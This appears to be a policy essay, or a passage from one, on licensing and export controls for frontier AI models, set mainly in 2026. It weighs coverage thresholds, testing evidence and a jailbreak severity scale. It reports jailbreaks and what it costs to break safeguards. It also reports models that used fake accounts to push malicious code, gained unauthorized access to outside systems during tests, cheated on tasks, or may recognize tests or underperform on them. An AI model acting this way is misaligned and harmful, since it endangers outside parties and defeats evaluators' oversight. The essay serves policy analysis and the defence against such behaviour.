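Critics on the right and left say the government has in effect created a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning group, called the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used similar words in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. In its view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI agreed to a limited release because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

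The timing supports the critics, since OpenAI accepted the limits two weeks after the June 12 letter. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain all of its cooperation. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies take part to be in the government's "good graces", which is a weaker motive than fear. Kessler's July remark about developers who ignore the voluntary option is better evidence for the critics.

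The White House is right that no law required OpenAI to wait, but a company that expects a letter like the one Anthropic received if it refuses is not really free to refuse. In some ways a license would be better for the developer, because it could apply for one, receive a written decision and know the conditions.

### The case against negotiation

Negotiation makes it hard to treat similar companies alike. OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 comparable to Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026), yet Anthropic got a legal order with a threat of penalties while OpenAI got a request. Some of the difference is defensible, because Fable 5 was already on sale and Amazon had reported a jailbreak, whereas OpenAI had not yet released its model.

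The treatment of Mythos 5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic had already limited the model to vetted organizations, as officials asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6. The unequal treatment lasted about two weeks, until Commerce partly restored access on June 26 and put the two models in roughly the same position. Written criteria would probably have prevented the difference.

The government was also fighting Anthropic in court, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that this made it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. The Center for American Progress, which is very hostile to the administration, concedes that the government's action on Mythos may have been legitimate but worries mainly about future abuse. Officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a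 company the president's family had invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse if the criteria and the list of partners were secret.

Another complaint is that private talks favor large companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, and Stan notes that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The large developers can therefore plan around rules that their competitors have not read. It is less clear whether this gains them customers. Nolan reports both a worry that buyers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" and the opposite view, that the exemption for open models helps smaller companies catch up. So far, officials are known to have held back releases only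 from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers.

Foreign customers may also lose trust in American suppliers. Five Democratic senators warned in an August 3 letter that unpredictable restrictions could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Britain, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objected that a narrow group was deciding who may use frontier models on terms nobody else could see.

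William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, gives the history behind this worry in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Adversaries get technology with military uses if the government controls too little, but if it controls too much, American companies lose the revenue that pays for their next products, and foreign buyers switch to alternatives that may be worse at first but improve. Reinsch says this happened with several technologies, including night vision equipment, communications satellites, encryption and semiconductors. He thinks the hawks underestimate the harm to American industry and the doves underestimate how much technology will leak to China and Russia. He doubts any technical fix for a model will be permanent and concludes that the best policy is to innovate faster.

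Reinsch's dilemma is about how strict controls should be, so publishing the criteria would not resolve it. A very strict published rule could drive away as many customers as a private letter. Negotiation does additional harm because its outcomes are unpredictable. A foreign bank can work around a rule that bars it from one model, but it would struggle to build a product on a model that officials might switch off without warning. It is also too early to know how many customers have left, and complaints from French politicians don't show that companies are cancelling contracts.

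### The case for official discretion

Discretion lets officials act quickly. Commerce acted about a day after Amazon's warning. An agency that first had to write a rule and invite comments could not have acted that soon. If a model were helping foreign spies break into power stations, few people would want officials to wait. The Center for American Progress itself suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review.

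This is a good argument for being able to stop a model quickly, but a weaker defense of the following 18 days, when Anthropic did not know what would satisfy the government. It also does not apply to GPT-5.6. The White House had seen what that model could do before OpenAI launched it, so officials had time to state what they wanted from the tests.

Some of the evidence must also stay secret. Officials may know from intelligence sources that a particular customer works for a foreign military, and publishing that could expose the source. It also makes sense to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen. But an agency can publish the level of ability that matters and withhold the questions, as examiners do. The five senators asked the administration for a similar division, with an unclassified reply and a classified annex if necessary.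 Officials chose not to classify the framework, so secrecy is a particularly weak reason for withholding it.

A more serious difficulty is that technical rules go out of date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with it on a test of exploiting software flaws. A threshold meant to single out one exceptional model would have caught two companies' models by the end of June, and officials would have needed to revise it soon afterwards.

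That is a reason to review the threshold often, perhaps every few months, rather than to leave it undefined. The executive order already lets the NSA director set it without new legislation, and the same administration published numerical limits for a fast-moving technology in its chip rule of January 2026. If the terms are vague, a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that early review may catch dangerous abilities sooner, but that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join or the review is too short.

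Finally, negotiation gives officials leverage to get defects fixed. The shutdown gave Anthropic a strong financial reason to finish its new classifier quickly, although it might have trained one anyway. There is less evidence that delaying GPT-5.6 led to any fixes. OpenAI says it had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for jailbreaks, and neither the company nor CAISI appears to have published what changed because of the government's tests.

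Under published criteria, an agency could still refuse a license until the developer fixed the defect, but it would lose the freedom to make unrelated demands. Officials may sometimes regret that, because this freedom got them early access to Anthropic's next model, which is probably useful to them. The same freedom also allowed the demand for 15% of Nvidia's revenue. A written list of permitted license conditions could allow security testing and exclude payments.

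## Which models should need a license?

A published list of license conditions is only useful if developers know which models it applies to. Export law settles this with a coverage rule that describes which items need a license, such as an entry on BIS's control list. The rule only determines whether a developer has to apply for a license, so a government could cover every frontier model and still approve nearly every export. Commerce had no such rule for frontier models in June 2026, and Lutnick's letter named two models instead.

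A good coverage rule lets developers classify their own models before launch without asking an official, is hard to dodge, and does not go out of date within months. Governments can base the rule on any of four measures, each of which fails to meet at least one of these requirements: the computing power used in training, the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model's weights), what the model can do, or whether anyone can already download an equally good model.

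### Training compute and entry 4E091

The only US control-list entry for model weights, 4E091, used training compute to determine which models needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in January 2025 for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was more than 10²⁶ computational operations in training (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The entry required a license worldwide, with an exception for most exports to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries. BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad with American technology, and its *AI Diffusion Rule* warned American cloud providers to be careful when helping certain foreign-owned customers train a model above the threshold.

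A compute threshold is quick to apply and easy to understand. The developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing it will use, and officials can check the figure against records of chips and cloud services. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

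Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published five months after Llama 3.1, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet DeepSeek reported better results on most benchmarks. A developer can also stay under the threshold deliberately by training a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the ability for a fraction of the computing.

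BIS did anticipate that its rule would age as open models improved. Entry 4E091 excluded models whose weights are freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* noted, and BIS also meant to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen with the best open model. This was sensible, but it made the rule less clear. A developer can count operations on its own, but it needs an agreed way to compare models to show that its model is less powerful than an open one.

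The exclusion of open weights also created an odd incentive to publish them. A company might have needed a license to send its weights to one foreign customer, but it would not have needed one to publish them for everybody. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they are public, so publication is the last point at which restricting them could work. The exclusion did little harm as long as the best open models were well behind the closed ones. If an open model took the lead, the rule would have exempted the most capable model in the world.

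Nobody learned how 4E091 would work in practice. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a new rule for review that was meant to rescind parts of the 2025 rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally delete 4E091 until the chip rule of November 19, 2026, which kept some of the 2025 rule's chip provisions, according to Morrison Foerster.

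The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick sent his June letter, but it would not have helped him. It covered only copies of the weights, and Anthropic was selling access over the internet.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China proposed a broader rule on October 16, 2026. In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology asked for comments on adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar panels. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a license to export restricted ones.

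The draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests, which Rong (2026), in *China's "AI ban" shakes the world*, lists as:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability that ranks among the top ten in the world

A model of any size can also fall under the rules because of its training data. The draft prohibits exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law, and restricts those trained on "important data", the class below it.

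Several tests together catch models that a single test would miss. Rong reports that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but is in the top ten. A parameter threshold is even easier to apply than a compute threshold, because anyone with the file can count the parameters, but it is the weakest of the three tests as a measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 but needed far less computing, so the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A developer could also avoid a 2-trillion-parameter threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion, and would probably lose very little.

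In practice, the public-domain exemption matters more than the numbers. The ministries exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong concludes that the new rules will not really restrict V4-Pro, because DeepSeek had published its weights, or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it is not exempt. Future open releases would formally need a license, but Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies* (2026) reports that they would qualify for an automatic one. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry spokesperson answers questions* (2026) that companies would essentially be able to export as soon as they filed.

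The spokesperson also distinguished exports from services more clearly than Washington has. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is a technology export, though a Chinese company that uses its own foreign cloud can get an automatic license. Foreigners' use of the same model through an app, a website or an API (which lets other software send the model requests) is not a technology export. BIS made a similar distinction in its older advisory opinions on hosted software, which the law firm Wiley reviews in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

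These exemptions suggest that Beijing worries at least as much about who owns Chinese AI as about what foreigners can do with it. A company can publish a model's weights to the whole world with an automatic license, but may need an individual license to install the same model for a single foreign customer without publishing it. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be taken over by Meta, before Chinese regulators blocked the deal. But some of the other entries are plainly about danger. The draft prohibits exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restricts exporting technology for using AI to find software flaws.

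One part of the announcement has been in force since October 16. Exporters of the listed technologies must now register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership abroad, license foreign use or pass control of the technology's owner to a foreigner. This includes exports that had begun but were not complete by that date. Companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, and then report the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The announcement mentions no approval or waiting period.

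The first registrations were quick. Yuyuan Tantian's *What is the "China AI ban" about?*, from a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates the news to October 22, six days after the announcement. This is good evidence that a filing requirement need not cause much delay, although the source is friendly to the government and the government had strong reasons to treat two such prominent companies well.

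A lawyer who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had kept adjusting the AI entries for several months as the industry changed. She said companies now want clearer practical guidance. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue or a summary of the comments since the comment period closed on November 15, so the numerical tests are still a draft and the registration duty continues. The spokesperson has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but did not say how often officials would check.

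### Measuring what a model can do

A capability test measures what officials are worried about. If the concern is hacking, it makes little difference whether a model has one trillion parameters or three. A threshold based on capability also stays useful longer than one based on compute, because a model that can hack into a power station is dangerous however little compute its developer used to train it. But testing is slower, because someone has to run the tests on a nearly finished model. The results also depend on which tools the model gets and how many attempts it has, and a developer that wants to avoid a license has a reason to make its model do badly on the tests.

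The United States already uses a threshold of this kind in its voluntary review. The NSA's classified benchmark may be a good measure, but it lacks clarity. The review exempts models with downloadable weights, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

China's draft sets numerical thresholds for capability. According to Rong, it restricts technology for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) that can break a job into at least 20 subtasks with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. Separate thresholds cover systems in which at least 60 agents work at once and agents that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. The success rate depends on the difficulty of the subtasks, so unless the ministries publish a standard set, a company could choose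 hard ones and score below the limit. Twenty subtasks also looks like a low threshold at the end of 2026, when agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

Requiring licenses for the ten highest-ranked models avoids the need to keep raising a numerical threshold, because the top ten changes whenever someone releases a better model. But the rule would cover ten models even if none of them were dangerous. A developer cannot be sure of a model's rank before launch, and officials need to settle which leaderboard counts and whether versions of one model are ranked separately. If they are, a company could push its older models out of the top ten by releasing several versions of a new one.

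A licensing agency could instead require a license for models that exceed human ability by more than a set limit. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of this kind on November 30, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Their aim was to pace AI development rather than to regulate exports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity.

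Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averages −ln p over the whole text, and raises e to the power of that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The test takes little compute and produces a single number. Unlike a compute threshold, it measures the result of training, so a developer cannot avoid it by finding a more efficient training method.

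Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This training can make a model better at hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

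These objections are even stronger for export licensing. Companies that have agreed to slow down together may want the measurement to work, but a developer that can avoid a license by scoring badly has a commercial reason to defeat it. It could, for example, submit a version whose text predictions had worsened during later training. The agency would have to test the model as it was before that training, on text that no developer had used, and correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Perplexity might still help officials decide which models to examine more closely, but a model with an unremarkable score could be very good at hacking.

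### When a refusal stops mattering

A dangerous model may not be worth controlling if the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere. BIS's regulations have long included a test for foreign availability, which is met when a foreign source can supply an item of comparable quality in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. Open weights meet the quantity condition because anyone can copy the file, but it is harder to determine whether the quality is comparable. US satellite-imaging rules already sort systems by what is available elsewhere, and entry 4E091 would have done something similar for models.

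Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the task. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and found a gap of six to seven months in its October 2026 article, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

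These figures can be used to estimate roughly how long refusing a license would keep a capability from a foreign buyer. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026. If open models took three months to catch up on general office work, a foreign company that was refused Fable 5 would have had a comparable open model by about September 9. For hacking, it would have had one between December 9 and January 9, 2027. These lags are averages, and a model that is unusually far ahead at launch, as Mythos seemed to be, will take longer to match. On easier tasks, a refusal may have no effect even at launch. For example, Anthropic found that a Chinese open model could already identify the flaws in Amazon's report.

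Officials should therefore compare models on the ability that worries them. If they used the general lag of three months to decide when to drop a control on hacking, they would drop it three or four months too early. If they used the longer hacking lag for every control, foreign companies would lose ordinary business tools for months with no benefit to security.

The recipient also has to be able to run the open model. A model with 2 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold it. A foreign intelligence service can manage that without much trouble. A small company probably can't buy the chips and would have to rent the model from a hosting firm. Refusing a license may therefore stop making a difference sooner for the buyers Commerce fears most than for low-risk ones.

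Controls can still delay access. Refusing one model has only a temporary effect, but if a government also refuses each later model, the recipient stays several months behind for as long as the policy lasts. Six months may be enough for defenders to find and repair many of the flaws that a new model can exploit. Refusing access could also lengthen the lag if open developers train their models on the answers of closed ones. Whether the delay is worth the lost sales depends on how much defenders do in that time.

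The lag between closed and open models also depends partly on Chinese policy. American controls could in principle apply to Ergo's weights before Amazon published an update, but they cannot apply to Kimi's. If China stopped granting automatic licenses for open releases, the relevant comparison might become the American model, and the general lag would grow from about three months to about six. An American coverage rule based on a fixed lag would then be wrong. A rule that compared each closed model with the best open one at the time would adjust to the change, but someone would need to repeat the comparison every few months.

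### A temporary control while officials write a rule

A new model may be dangerous in a way that no existing threshold covers. BIS can temporarily control such an item under a category called 0Y521 while it works out a lasting rule. With the agreement of the State and Defense Departments, BIS can add an item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The control lasts one year. BIS can ordinarily extend it twice, a year at a time, if the United States has proposed that other countries adopt the same control.

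BIS used the category for AI software in January 2020. The entry covered software for training a neural network to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images, and exporters needed a license for every country except Canada. It took effect on the day BIS published it, and the public had two months to comment afterwards. To fall under the control, the software had to:

- have a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object
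- adjust those examples for scale, color and rotation
- train the network on them
- use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns

The rule covered only software with all four features, so it was clear and affected few companies. But a developer could apparently avoid it just by leaving out the graphical interface. BIS renewed the control when its first year ended.

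One important advantage of an 0Y521 entry over the June letter is that BIS would have had to publish a description of what it was controlling, so OpenAI and Google could have checked their own models against it. The entry might have taken a few days longer, because State and Defense would have had to agree, and it would not have settled whether hosted access is an export. Its one-year term is also too long for AI. A year is nearly twice the lag that Epoch AI found for hacking and four times Raschka's general figure, so an entry for a model like Fable 5 would need to expire much sooner.

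## What evidence should decide an application, and how far can it be trusted?

Once a model falls under a coverage rule, a reviewer has to find out what dangerous help the model gives beyond existing tools, how well its safeguards hold, how secure its weights are, who the recipient is, and whether anyone would notice misuse. Laboratory tests provide a good deal of evidence about the model and its safeguards, but the reviewer has to rely mainly on records to assess the recipient.

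Developers already produce much of this evidence for their own purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual procedure among its members, which are large AI developers. A company names the main risks, sets thresholds of dangerous capability, tests whether its model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. The Forum concedes that thresholds for hacking are hard to set and test.

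An applicant could submit the results as a safety case, a written argument that leads from the evidence to the claim that the risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offered a template for hacking risks, based on the claim that the AI is not good enough at hacking to do serious harm. No developer could honestly make that claim for Mythos 5, so an application for such a model has to rest on its safeguards and on who will get access.

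### What the model adds

Testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, since refusals would hide its abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

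This is vivid evidence of what the model can do, but a licensing decision depends on how much the model adds to what the recipient already has. A reviewer could measure this by giving the same hacking tasks to separate groups of skilled people using ordinary tools, the best open model, or the applicant's model.

Tests of general skill are a poor basis for deciding an application, because the same skill can have both harmful and legitimate uses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, noted in its *Progress Report* (2026) that current AI agents can recreate some complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. An agent that can do this could probably help write attack software, but a bank would need the same skill to replace its old payroll program.

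### How well the safeguards hold

Testers then switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them. The research organization FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026) reported that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

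The price of breaking a model's safeguards is a useful measure for a licensing agency because officials can compare it with what a likely attacker could spend. Three hundred dollars would hardly deter a teenager, and a foreign intelligence service could afford many thousands of times as much. The results are also awkward for the government, which a few weeks earlier had interrupted or delayed the release of the two models whose safeguards held. Officials had other reasons to worry about those models, since more capable models need better safeguards. Still, nobody in the government appears to have asked for a license for the two models whose safeguards broke.

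The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports a different measure, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its November 2026 results for requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, 12 would give a better-than-even chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon, and 50 would do the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. In practice attempts are not independent, and a provider that monitors its accounts may close one long before the fiftieth attempt. A given success rate is therefore much more worrying if the provider does not monitor its users.

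Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, tested a range of models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model broke the rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%. A reviewer who refuses a license for one of the best two may therefore send the customer to a model that answers hundreds of the same prompts.

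That comparison shows how readily the models answer, not how much the answers would help an attacker. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the request and the response separately, and having cyber experts judge what the model built. They also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. Licensing reviewers should do the same, because otherwise an applicant can get an excellent score by making its model useless to network defenders.

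### Weights, recipients and monitoring

The security of a model's weights matters most when a customer receives a copy, but a thief can also steal them from a provider that sells only hosted access. The natural evidence is a test in which hired attackers try to steal the weights, together with a record of every person and program that can read them. METR already has AI agents try to hack its own infrastructure as one of their open-ended tasks. An agency could have someone test an applicant's security in the same way, with the applicant's permission.

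A written description of the security arrangements is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. An outside company had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet. Everyone involved would presumably have described the tests as isolated on an application form, and believed it.

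Benchmarks can't identify the recipient, so the reviewer needs company registers, ownership records, a statement of what the customer will use the model for, and whatever the intelligence agencies know. For hosted access, the provider also has to know who its users are, and in June Anthropic did not. According to a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association of IT auditors, Anthropic changed its privacy terms within days of the government's letter so that it could ask users to identify themselves. That helps with ordinary users, but a foreign intelligence officer can obtain a passport that raises no suspicion.

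The strength of the safeguards needed also depends on who receives the model. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, from uses it prohibits outright to benign ones. Fable 5 blocks penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a client's system) as a high-risk use, although security professionals do it every day. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authorization, and it expects to keep blocking such work until it can limit access to people it knows. A reviewer could sensibly approve weaker safeguards for a vetted security firm than for the general public.

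The provider's logs should show whether anyone would notice misuse, but only if the provider can search them reliably. After the test incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

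The larger search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. The company was also looking for its own models' mistakes, which nobody was trying to hide, whereas customers who misuse a model will try to look innocent. A reviewer could get a better estimate by having someone plant a few hundred realistic examples of misuse in a test log and counting how many the monitoring team finds without being told where they are.

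### Scoring a jailbreak

Some evidence arrives only after an agency has approved a model, when somebody reports a way past its safeguards. In June, neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to judge how bad such a report was. Anthropic proposed four criteria on June 30, and in early July the company published a fuller draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The criteria are:

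- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker has to know which parts to trust.
- breadth, or how many kinds of target and task the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
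- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is 0, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it may be. The assessor can raise the final level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as a single answer that reveals a serious flaw in widely used software, or a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon.

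Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high, but one that finds it today would score 0 because every security scanner already detects it. Because the score can change while the model's behavior stays the same, a severity score needs a date and a list of the tools that the assessor compared the model with.

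The newest rating system comes from the Frontier Model Forum. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Forum had proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's, so the large developers seem to be converging on what to measure.

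Adding the scores is questionable because a jailbreak that gives attackers very little help but is easy to find online can get the same total as one that gives them expert help but is hard to find. An assessor can correct for this by raising the rating of the more dangerous one. If officials adopted the scale for licensing, they would need to give written reasons whenever they raised a rating, or this final step would be as open-ended as the June negotiations.

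### The June report on this scale

The two sides' accounts of Amazon's report lead to very different scores, as the table shows. The ratings are approximate, except for the top capability score, which follows from the officials' claim that the jailbreak unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | Officials' account | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
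| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models matched the results | 4, because users got the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | The same tasks on weaker models, with equal attempts and equal guidance |
| Breadth | Low: several known flaws and one exploit | High: any hacking task | The technique tried on many kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: routine defensive work | High: a working cyber weapon | The number of prompts and retries Amazon needed |
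| Discoverability | Low: Amazon did not publish the technique | Higher, if other companies also found it | Whether those companies found it independently |
| Result | CJS-0 | At or near CJS-4 | |

The score depends almost entirely on the capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the assessor never reaches the other rows. The think tank CNAS took the report more seriously. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies jailbroke Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. If several teams found the same technique within days of the launch, it cannot have been very hard to discover, but it still scores CJS-0 if it gives attackers nothing new.

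A middle reading is also possible if the weaker models needed more attempts or heavier hints than Fable 5. The capability gain might then be 1, and the other criteria would count. On the public evidence, the report probably belongs at CJS-0 or just above it, because nobody has published an example that the weaker models could not match.

Anthropic wrote the rule about zero capability gain within weeks of losing its two best products over a report. By the company's own account, that report would score zero under the rule. The rule is still sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers no added capability poses little threat. But a developer should not score reports against its own model on a scale it wrote, and an agency would do well to settle the scale before the next report comes in.

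### Why a good result can mislead

A test shows only what one group of testers got a model to do. If they don't try hard, a dangerous model can look harmless and weak safeguards can look strong. In July, FAR.AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both reports can be true, because FAR.AI's result covers only one team's methods and budget. Testers should therefore state how much time and money they spent, which tools the model had and how many attempts they made. An agency can then reject a passing result if the testers made less effort than a likely attacker would.

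The model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test. A reviewer would draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations, since a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test may behave badly for a customer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

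A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. METR looked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back. The same check found many cases in which GPT-5 had cheated on its tasks. Reading the reasoning is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the model writing down what it is doing and on the developer letting outsiders see it.

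Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a developer has made its model safer or only trained it to do well on safety tests. She is concerned with the risk that people could lose control of AI, and she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring it. It is easier to measure whether a model refuses to write malware, but the same problem arises if the developer knows the questions in advance, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

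Even an accurate test result goes out of date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier less than three weeks after launch and says it may change its classifiers again as it learns from their use. A later version may have stronger safeguards, or weaker ones if the company relaxes them for customers whose harmless requests were being blocked. A license should therefore name the version tested, and the holder should report changes that could affect the result. METR argues in its 2026 progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than testing each model at release. An export agency that relied on such assessments would make fewer decisions about individual models, but it would have to trust the company for longer between assessments.

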